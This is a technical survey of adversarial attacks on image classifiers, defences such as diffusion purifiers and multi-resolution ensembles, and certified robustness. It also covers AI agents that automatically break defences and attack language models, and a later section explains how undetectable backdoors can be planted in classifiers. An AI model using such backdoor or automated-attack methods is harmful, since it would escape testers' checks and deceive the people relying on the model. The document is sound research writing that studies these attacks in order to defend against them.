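Attack papers arguably face laxer standards than defence papers. A defence has to withstand every attack anyone can think of, while an attacker can try many methods, tune them on the test images and publish the one that works. Attackers also choose which defences to examine, and few readers check whether the attackers reimplemented those defences correctly.

Much of this imbalance comes from what defenders and attackers are trying to show. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. An adversarial example is then a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the defended classifier on it, however the attacker found it. Zimmermann and colleagues even think that too much is asked of critics, who have to produce a working attack when pointing out a flaw in the evaluation should be enough.

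The complaint is stronger when an attack paper claims more than its examples show. The 2018 mistake about stochastic activation pruning came from a faulty reimplementation, and adversarial examples for the wrong model could not have shown whether the defence worked. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that breaking one version of a defence doesn't show that the idea behind it is worthless. They released their code and contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences before publication. All but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

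### AI agents as attackers

Designing an attack for each defence takes expert time, which is one reason weak evaluations persist. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce adversarial images that fool the defence.

In the first version of their paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could get the code of only 46 papers to run, which gave them 51 implementations. The rest often failed because it relied on outdated software. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a self-study course that had rewritten published ideas as clean exercises.

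The best ensemble of agents in the final version broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 on its own broke 79% and 30%, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% and 13%. The two models were almost equal on the exercises but not on the real defences, so success on clean code is a poor guide to how well an agent will handle real research code. Some of the defences already had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, but this probably helped little, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not improve its success rate much in the early tests. The researchers caution that breaking one of their implementations does not definitively break the defence, since they sometimes had to simplify it or guess its settings.

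These results come from models released by mid-2025, and the latest model in the project's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude Sonnet 3.7. Agents have improved a great deal since then. In 2026, Panfilov and colleagues used agents to attack language models without human help, and the agents' attacks beat more than 30 existing methods. The 37% figure therefore probably understates what current agents could do to image defences, and the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks looks much weaker than it did in 2020.

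## Purifiers and ensembles, 2022–2026

Two more recent defences did well against AutoAttack but then lost much of their measured robustness to attacks designed for them. DiffPure cleans each picture with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, before classifying it. "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines predictions from many layers of one network, which receives noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions. Both rely heavily on randomness and give some real protection, so they are harder to judge than a defence whose accuracy under attack falls to 0%.

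### Cleaning a picture with noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Starting from pure noise, it can generate a new picture by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence with three steps:

1. Mix the input $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$, giving $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$.
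2. Run the diffusion model's denoising steps, each of which removes some noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure runs the noising process a tenth of the way to pure noise, then removes the noise in about 100 steps. With the usual noise schedule, $\alpha$ is about 0.90 at the end of the noising, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41/255, five times the attacker's budget of 8/255. This much noise is meant to swamp the attack but leave the object recognisable.

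Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never moves the distributions of clean and attacked pictures further apart, and they bounded the distance between the clean picture and the purified one. This bound includes the full length of the attacker's change plus other terms, so it can never reach zero, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM*. The bound therefore doesn't show that the purifier removes the attack.

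DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, over five points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same size trained without extra data. The test used 512 images and averaged 20 gradients per attack step. DiffPure doesn't require retraining the classifier and isn't specific to one kind of attack. Under ℓ2 changes of length 1, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure kept 70.9% accuracy, while one adversarially trained on ℓ∞ changes kept 19.2%.

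### Why the gradient is hard to compute

An attacker who uses DiffPure's gradient has to differentiate through about 100 sequential runs of a large network. Backpropagation normally keeps every intermediate value in memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five denoising steps of a 2 GB model can take 25 GB, so 100 steps would need several hundred GB. The derivatives can also vanish or explode over such a long chain, as in Defense-GAN, and every run draws new noise.

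BPDA avoids the chain by treating the purifier as the identity on the backward pass. That works fairly well for JPEG compression and blurring filters, which return nearly the same picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that diffusion purifiers make stronger, structured changes even to clean pictures, so the identity is a poor substitute. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that attacked CIFAR-10 pictures were an average Euclidean distance of 1.08 from the clean originals before purification and 3.64 after it.

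Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards along the denoising path. The method needs very little memory and is exact in theory. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) notes that in practice it depends on a numerical solver that can perform badly.

Checkpointing avoids this problem but is slower. The attacker saves only the image after each denoising step. To compute the gradient, the attacker works backward through the steps, rerunning each one from its saved image, differentiating it, and discarding its intermediate results before moving to the step before. Memory then holds the intermediate results of one step instead of 100.

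### From 70.64% to 45.83%

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether attacks developed for adversarially trained networks were the right test for purifiers. They found that PGD with averaged gradients (EOT) was stronger than AutoAttack against random purifiers. Li and colleagues went further, using checkpointing, 200 PGD steps and 20 averaged gradients per step. They compared their result with earlier ones on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

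| Evaluation of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | 45.83% |

The original 71.29% result was for a larger classifier than the one that kept 70.64%. Li and colleagues' attack runs the denoiser about 400,000 times per picture, not counting the computation of derivatives. Doubling the steps or the number of averaged gradients changed the result by less than half a percentage point, so more computation of the same kind would probably not help.

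Under the stronger attack, DiffPure lost its lead over adversarial training on ℓ∞ changes and fell far behind the best adversarially trained network in Li and colleagues' comparison, which kept 70.72% accuracy. It still led on other kinds of change. With ℓ2 changes of length 1, a faster version of DiffPure kept 60.8% accuracy, compared with 28.98% for the same adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues' own purifier, ADBM, learns to turn noisy attacked pictures into clean ones. It beat the faster DiffPure on both kinds of change, keeping 47.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 63.3% under ℓ2.

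### One run or ten

Other researchers designed attacks for purifiers. *DiffAttack* (2023) saves memory by differentiating the purification process one segment at a time, and adds a loss at intermediate denoising steps. In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues argued that averaging gradients over all noise draws can mislead an attack, so they concentrated on the draws where it could succeed. They also argued that testing each adversarial example only once understates the danger, because an attacker may be able to submit the same picture again.

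*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) claimed that every earlier implementation of checkpointing for purifiers had faults. Some averaged too few gradients. A widely used solver library rounded the time steps, so the rerun of a step could use slightly different times from the original run. Some purifiers use the input picture to guide the denoising, and the earlier code left this path out of the gradient.

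The omission was most serious for MimicDiffusion, which generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. The original evaluation therefore attacked without a meaningful gradient and reported 92.67% robust accuracy. After Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives, robust accuracy was only 25.78% with a majority vote over 128 runs.

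The evidence of faulty gradients is more mixed for DiffPure. With one purification per picture, Kassis and colleagues' corrected attack left 48.05% accuracy, compared with 62.11% in one earlier study. Li and colleagues reported a lower figure, 45.83%, but Kassis and colleagues used only 10 attack steps.

They obtained much lower figures by running the purifier ten times on each picture. DiffPure's accuracy was 17.19% when a single wrong answer in ten runs was enough to count as a failure, and 39.45% when the majority answer decided. Much of this difference comes from the repeated runs, since a picture that fools the system on one run in six has an 84% chance of fooling it at least once in ten. But the gradients mattered too, since Wang and colleagues had reported 36.91% under the stricter rule for an attack without their special method.

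Kassis and colleagues also reran DiffAttack and DiffHammer with corrected gradients. Under majority voting, these attacks left DiffPure with 39.45% and 38.28%, almost the same as the standard attack. With BPDA it kept 72.27%. So an accurate gradient was worth far more than the special features of either attack. (All these tests used 256 pictures.)

*DiffBreak* includes a theorem that gradient attacks steer the diffusion model into producing adversarial images. The attack changes only the input, not the model's weights, so the theorem mostly formalises the simpler point that the denoiser is itself a neural network, and an attacker can exploit its errors as well as the classifier's.

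### Randomness and compression

A purifier could protect a classifier by removing the attack or by making its own behaviour unpredictable. To separate these effects, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker the purifier's random noise as well as the weights. They tested one purifier that draws noise only at the start and a second that also draws it at every denoising step. An attacker who knew the starting noise could remove nearly all of the first purifier's robustness. The second kept a good part of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise from every step.

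The loss landscape was consistent with this. The loss rose slowly along the direction an attacker finds by averaging gradients, but steeply along the direction found by an attacker who knows the noise. So the purifier had not flattened the loss the way adversarial training does.

Liu and Wei measured the same effect on a CIFAR-10 purifier. It kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD when the attacker did not know the noise, 59.3% when the attacker averaged gradients, and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise. The most effective adversarial perturbations for two different noise draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.08. Averaging gradients raised the similarity to the most effective perturbation for the tested draw to 0.17, which is still low.

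Liu and Wei call the protection that randomness provides gradient masking, which seems only partly right. When they computed changes for one draw of the noise and tested them on another, accuracy was 77.4%. An attacker who can't predict the noise therefore needs a single change that works for most draws. For some pictures there may be no such change within the budget, in which case the noise isn't hiding an error the attacker could have used. But the protection weakens if the attacker can predict the random numbers or keep resubmitting the picture.

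The remaining 23.7% comes from compression. With the noise fixed, the purifier sends similar pictures to nearly the same place: a cloud of altered pictures with a radius of 1.00 shrank to 0.24. That place may be far from the clean picture, but if the classifier labels it correctly, the attacker has less room to move the result across a boundary. More noise and more denoising steps compressed the pictures further:

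| Denoising steps | Average size of a small change after purification | Accuracy, same noise in attack and test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 42% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

As compression increased, robust accuracy followed the same curve across several types of diffusion purifier. This is good evidence that purifiers do something useful besides adding randomness, though not in the way Nie and colleagues supposed. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise finds that purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth or redirect the attacker's change.

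The two kinds of protection can be improved in different ways. Liu and colleagues trained the diffusion model on adversarial changes, rearranged to resemble the Gaussian noise it is designed to remove, and report consistent gains in robustness. Adding randomness could also make attacks harder, but it would not improve the purifier's behaviour when the attacker knows the random draw.

### Low-frequency changes

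The attacks described so far limit either the change to each pixel or the overall size of the change. *DiffBreak* also introduced a low-frequency attack that instead keeps LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look based on the internal values of a neural network, below 0.05. Ordinary attacks change each pixel almost independently of its neighbours, and the purifier's noise easily drowns out such fine patterns. The low-frequency attack passes the picture through a chain of smoothing filters, with separate settings for every pixel, and adjusts the filters and the picture together to fool the classifier.

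DiffPure kept only 2.73% and 3.13% accuracy with two CIFAR-10 classifiers, even with majority voting over 128 runs. On ImageNet, where the vote used fewer runs, it kept 0.00% with all three classifiers tested. Combining DiffPure with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier didn't help, leaving 0.78% accuracy.

This attacker can make changes that the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids, so these figures don't replace the 45.83% or 39.45% measured under that limit. They show that DiffPure resists several kinds of attack but not every change that people would overlook. Adversarial training also fails under this attack, which suggests that the very low accuracy is partly due to the different limit and not only to better gradients.

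### Purifiers that claim to survive

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports that accuracy under the low-frequency attack is 0.0% with two standard diffusion purifiers and 90.10% with a version of the paper's own purifier. The gap is convincing, but the 90.10% is imprecise because the test used only 64 images and three trials.

TARO updates the input repeatedly instead of running the usual denoising process once. At each update, it adds different amounts of noise to the current picture and denoises each copy. The copy with more noise gives a coarse estimate $u_c$ with less of the attack left in it, and the copy with less noise gives a fine estimate $u_f$ with more detail. The picture then moves toward

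$$u_c + \gamma(u_f - u_c)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much detail to restore. In the main tests, the version that combines two noise levels kept 88.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But the attacker used only 20 steps and a one-step approximation of the gradient. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full process on 128 pictures, accuracy fell to 71.09%.

The version that withstood the low-frequency attack also includes a model of adversarial changes, trained on generated attacks. Its accuracy was 87.50% under the full AutoAttack and 91.01% on clean pictures. Wesego and Rooshenas checked for one source of gradient masking, a command in their code that stops gradients from passing through the target. Removing it lowered accuracy under the main attack by only one or two points.

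That check is useful, but there are still reasons to doubt the 87.50% figure. It is 12 points above the best model on RobustBench and close to human accuracy on attacked images, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimated at roughly 90%. AutoAttack already overstated DiffPure's robustness by about 25 points, and TARO's repeated updates are at least as hard to differentiate. Planting known adversarial examples would be a good next test.

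### Ensemble everything everywhere

A defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan in 2024 seemed to avoid the cost of both purification and adversarial training. Its main steps are:

1. Shrink the picture to several resolutions, add noise, enlarge each copy to the original size, and add noise again. The code also shifts the copies and changes their contrast and colours at random.
2. Stack the copies into one input and pass it through the network once.
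3. Attach a small classifier to each of several layers, so that each layer produces its own logits.
4. Combine these logits with a rule called CrossMax.

CrossMax is meant to stop a few badly fooled layers from deciding the answer. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all the logits of that layer, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all the scores for that class. The final score for a class is its $k$-th highest value across the layers. The released code uses $k = 3$, but an example with three layers and $k = 2$ is easier to follow:

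| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer C (fooled) | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 3.7 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Averaging gives "dog" because of one extreme value, while CrossMax gives "cat". But raising layer C's dog logit from 12 to 13 leaves all three CrossMax scores unchanged, so the gradient with respect to that logit is zero. As in k-winners-take-all, the gradient also changes abruptly whenever the order of the values changes.

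The defence's inventors reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. When they started from a blank image and followed the defence's gradient toward "cat", with no limit on the change, cat-like features appeared. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Adversarially trained networks often have them, while attacks on ordinary networks usually produce what looks like noise. The cat-like features suggested that an attack could optimise through the defence, which seemed to count against gradient masking.

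Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found gradient masking using two existing tests. First, they plotted a slice of the loss with one axis pointing toward an adversarial example, and saw a surface full of sharp spikes. Fixing the defense's random choices made the surface much smoother but left a significant local minimum. Averaging over many random choices gave a usable overall slope with small spikes. Second, they planted adversarial examples in the network to check whether an attack could find them, and the original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time.

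Their main fix was to replace CrossMax with a simple average, attack that version, and then use the resulting pictures on the real defence. These are the accuracies at 8/255 on 100 test pictures, with each row adding to the attack above it from PGD onwards:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
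| Averaged gradients (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a logit-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

When a picture counted as broken if either this attack or a separate APGD-based attack succeeded, the figures were 10.9% and 13.6%. The measurements varied by about two points between runs, a small amount compared with the drop from AutoAttack's figures.

Gradients that look meaningful don't show that a classifier is robust. The blank-image demonstration allowed changes of any size. A gradient can be informative over long distances even when spikes block the search within 8/255. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced interpretable changes but turned out to have little robustness.

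### An error in the attack

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper wrongly reported almost zero robust accuracy. Their attack ran in rounds, and the total change from the original picture should have stayed within 8/255 throughout. The code instead measured each round's change from the previous round's picture, so the total could exceed that limit.

Fort discovered the mistake in December 2024 while trying to reproduce the attack, and the attackers promptly acknowledged it. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives the largest pixel change after each of the first four rounds as 8/255, 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255. With the default of 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255, and one published example had reached about 83/255. Changes that large are plainly visible, so the attack's success did not show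 that the defence could be fooled within the usual budget.

Fort accepted that correctly bounded attacks do some damage, but argued that the defence keeps meaningful robustness. In preliminary tests, he measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of its network. He also argued that some successful attacks change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes, people tended to choose the network's answer, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain.

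Two pictures with a limited choice of labels are weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues found interpretable changes in some of their corrected examples but not in others. If Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of human accuracy is roughly right, changes in what people see can't explain an accuracy of 11% on CIFAR-10.

The correction did not change the main conclusion, but it shows that attacks need to be checked as carefully as defences. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images to disk, then used a separate program to compare them with the originals and run the unmodified defence on them.

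## Proofs of robustness and the limits of testing, 2017–2026

Even carefully checked attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates give a lower bound by proving, for individual pictures, that no change within the budget alters the prediction. If attacks fool a classifier on 30% of test pictures and certificates cover 60%, its true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%.

For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the boundary is a certificate of robustness, because no shorter change can alter the prediction. In the toy model that distance is 0.111. The gradient of a deep network gives no such guarantee. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, notes that a gradient-based estimate of the worst-case loss holds only as the perturbation budget shrinks to zero, and is not a true upper bound. A proof requires a limit on the slope at every point the attacker can reach.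 Multiplying the limits of the layers gives such a limit, but it is often far too loose. With Szegedy and colleagues' figure of 790,000 for AlexNet, a logit gap of 10 would certify only changes shorter than about 0.00001.

### Solving small networks exactly

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed exact answers for small ReLU networks. Such a network consists of linear steps and units that are either on or off. Take a unit with input $x$, which lies somewhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and output $y = \max(x, 0)$. They added a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and wrote the unit as

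$$y \le x - l(1-a), \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le ua, \qquad y \ge 0$$

With $a = 0$, the last two conditions force $y$ to be 0. With $a = 1$, the first two force $y$ to equal $x$. The full problem also limits the pixel values and requires a wrong class to have the largest logit. A solver then either finds a picture that meets every condition, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists.

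Each on-off choice can double the work, so the method first looks for units that can't switch within the budget. Suppose a unit computes $2x_1 - 3x_2$, the logit gap of the toy model, near $(0.8,\ 0.4)$. With a budget of 0.05 per input, the value stays between 0.15 and 0.65, so the unit is always on. With a budget of 0.1, the value can fall to −0.1, and the solver has to consider both cases. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 could switch, and checking a picture took 3.5 seconds. An adversarially trained network of the same design had 546 such units and took 136 seconds.

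These are the error rates for that design, with a separate network trained for each budget by a method that lowers a provable bound on the loss:

| Dataset and budget (ℓ∞) | Clean | Under PGD | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% |

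The last row gives a range because the solver ran out of time on some pictures. PGD missed 6% of the errors at the smallest MNIST budget and 20% at the largest. It was most likely to miss an error when the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to search for the nearest adversarial examples to ten digits on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. They tried all nine wrong labels for each digit, and the search finished in 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average per-pixel change of 0.042, compared with a proven minimum of 0.038. For many of them, though, the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, and random starting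 steps did not help much. This slightly qualifies Mądry and colleagues' finding that all the peaks in the loss are about equally high.

The same method showed that PGD training does more than defeat current attacks. On 35 cases that finished for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, the proven distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, or 4.2 times. No later attack can undo that for those cases. (In 7 of the 35, training had brought the nearest error closer, by 12.8% on average.)

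These results are good evidence that gradient attacks work on networks that don't hide their gradients, but the networks were tiny or inaccurate. The largest that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 ReLUs and got 73% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures wrong. Faster verifiers replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler one. On small networks not trained for such verifiers, their best lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example was less than half the true distance under ℓ∞, so a picture they fail to certify may still be safe.

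### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to certify large networks without analysing their insides. Randomised smoothing, which others had proposed with looser guarantees, turns any classifier into a new one. The new classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the picture and returns the class that the original classifier gives most often. If $p_A$ is the probability of the top class under this noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up, no change with Euclidean length below

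$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

The proof looks for the worst possible classifier. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Of all the classifiers that call 90% of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses most from the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share of cat votes becomes

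$$\Phi\big(1.28 - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$$

which is 68% for a change of length 0.2 and 50% for one of length 0.32. Every other classifier keeps at least that share. The radius is also the largest that anyone can prove from the two probabilities alone, since the flat-boundary classifier fails just beyond it. For the toy model with $\sigma = 0.1$, class 1 gets 87% of the votes, and the formula returns 0.111, the exact distance to the boundary.

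Another way to see this is that smoothing limits the slope of the landscape. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, as a function of the picture, never has a slope above $1/\sigma$. This limit holds everywhere, including at pictures the attacker has not reached yet. For $\sigma = 0.25$ it is 4, so falling from 1.28 to 0 takes a change of at least 0.32 in the picture.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

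1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use 1 minus that limit for $p_B$.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

A certificate of this kind has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

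### Why this noise survives averaging

Random resizing and noise injection made the gradient hard to estimate, and EOT defeated them by averaging it over many random draws. Nothing limited how fast the averaged classifier could change, so there were still errors close to the input for an attacker to find. Randomized smoothing also averages over noise, but its theorem guarantees that the averaged classifier's prediction stays the same within a radius $R$ of the input. Even an attacker who knows the weights and $\sigma$, computes the averaged gradient exactly and searches indefinitely cannot change the prediction within that radius.

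The noise has to be fresh, because an attacker who knew the draws in advance could look for a picture that fools the vote for those draws, much as with diffusion purifiers. An attacker can also use a change slightly smaller than $R$ to bring the vote close to even, so that the classifier often abstains.

The cost in accuracy is large. On 500 ImageNet pictures, with the best of several noise levels for each radius, Cohen and colleagues reported:

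| Noise ($\sigma$) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, by ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0, 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the picture. The radii are also small per pixel. If every value in a CIFAR-10 picture changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.32 allows a change of only about 1.5/255 per value, well short of the usual 8/255.

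Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics card. Prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture with 100 copies, although the classifier then abstained on 12% of pictures. Extra sampling increases the radius only slightly, because even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit on $p_A$ stays just below 1 and the radius can't exceed about 3.8$\sigma$.

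### Certified results in 2026

No single result holds the record, because methods differ in the kind of change and the radius they cover. Smoothing remains common for ℓ2 changes. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 24.8% on ImageNet at 2.0, compared with 19% for Cohen and colleagues at the latter radius. These are the best figures in the paper's own comparison, which may omit some rival methods. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that methods based on diffusion models still lead on ImageNet but take 9 to 12 times as long as its own. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula, which makes certification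 almost ten times as fast.

The main alternative is to build a network whose layers can't increase the distance between two inputs. A gap of 1 between the top two logits then certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.71, and computing the certificate takes one pass through the network. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this design to billions of weights and leads its comparison on every measure except CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255 (0.42), where a 2022 network certifies 49.0% of pictures.

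Similar designs lead at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Progress has slowed for ordinary ReLU networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raised the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet by 0.37 points on average.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

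Some classifiers defeat testing altogether. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers the classifier but keeps a secret key, with which it can alter any application slightly and flip the decision. Without the key, no efficient test can tell the classifier from an honest one. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.) They prove this for three kinds of classifier:

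| Classifier | What the tester has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Answers to queries | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions) |
| One layer of random cosine features | All weights and the training data | At least one of two standard lattice problems is hard even for quantum computers |
| One layer of random ReLU features | All weights and the training data | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network is hard on average (planted clique) |

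The version for any classifier uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier's answer is changed. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature. Someone who reads the classifier's code still can't find an input on which it differs from the original, but could notice the checker. The proof of undetectability therefore covers only testers limited to queries.

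For the cosine features, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random weights. It hides a pattern in them so that adding one fixed change, the key, to any input flips the sign of every feature and therefore the answer. This backdoor is easy to copy because anyone who sees an altered input and its original can recover the key by subtracting the original.

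If the honest training method produces robust classifiers, a backdoored classifier has an adversarial example near every input but still passes every efficient test that the robust one passes. In the two versions of the backdoor where the tester sees all the weights, no efficient verifier can certify the honest classifiers at the backdoor's radius, because it would have to reject the backdoored ones and would therefore distinguish between them.

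But the theorem applies only when the trainer is dishonest. It does not show that honestly trained networks have errors that no attack can find, and its two stronger versions don't cover deep networks trained by gradient descent. Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that its answers stay the same but the gradient of every loss with respect to its weights is zero, and gradient descent therefore never changes them.

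Smoothing can help because it replaces the classifier instead of inspecting it. Averaging over noise removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise, no matter who trained the network. But a trainer who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding more noise reduces accuracy.

### Robustness from computational hardness

Cryptography can hide errors from a tester, and it may also be able to hide them from an attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) built a classifier that has adversarial examples, but no efficient attacker can find them. Each input arrives with a digital signature and the public key for checking it. The classifier rejects the input if the signature is invalid and otherwise classifies it as usual. To fool it, an attacker has to alter the input and forge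 a new signature.

An attacker with unlimited computing power can find the signature by trying every possibility, and because the signature is short, this alters few bits. An efficient attacker can't find it unless the signature scheme is insecure. An attacker also can't substitute their own public key, because an error-correcting code spreads the key over so many bits that changing it would alter more bits than the attack allows. To keep signatures short, the construction assumes one-way functions that take exponential time to reverse. A second construction always returns a label, but works only for a specially designed problem.

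Gradient masking is also meant to make errors hard to find, but it has no computational hardness behind it. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, distinguishes whether errors exist from whether a particular attack can reach them, and masking affects only the second. In a distilled network, for example, an attacker can still find the errors by using the logits or a surrogate model. Garg and colleagues prove that any efficient attack on the signature classifier would also forge signatures, but no defence broken in the 2018 case study had such a proof.

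They also prove the converse, that if efficient attackers do markedly worse than unlimited ones on a problem whose examples are easy to generate, then some problems in NP (those whose solutions are easy to check) must be hard on average. A defense that relies on attackers failing to find nearby errors therefore relies on some hard problem, which the defender should be able to name.

It is much less clear how to use this for photographs. The protection depends on someone signing the original data, and the classifier would reject a harmless crop as readily as an attack. Garg and colleagues leave open whether this method can make a practical image classifier robust.

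### Learning with a guarantee

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) gives a guarantee for the training method itself. The guarantee applies to normally distributed inputs and uses as its benchmark the classifiers for which, at every distance $r$, the chance of an input lying within $r$ of the boundary is at most $Kr$. The algorithm learns a classifier whose error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best of these. For a chosen $r$, the share of inputs within $r$ of the learned classifier's boundary is at most a constant times $Kr$.

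The algorithm fits a polynomial $Q(x, a)$, where the extra number $a$ stands roughly for distance to the boundary, under the constraint

$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\|_2 \le \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x,a)$$

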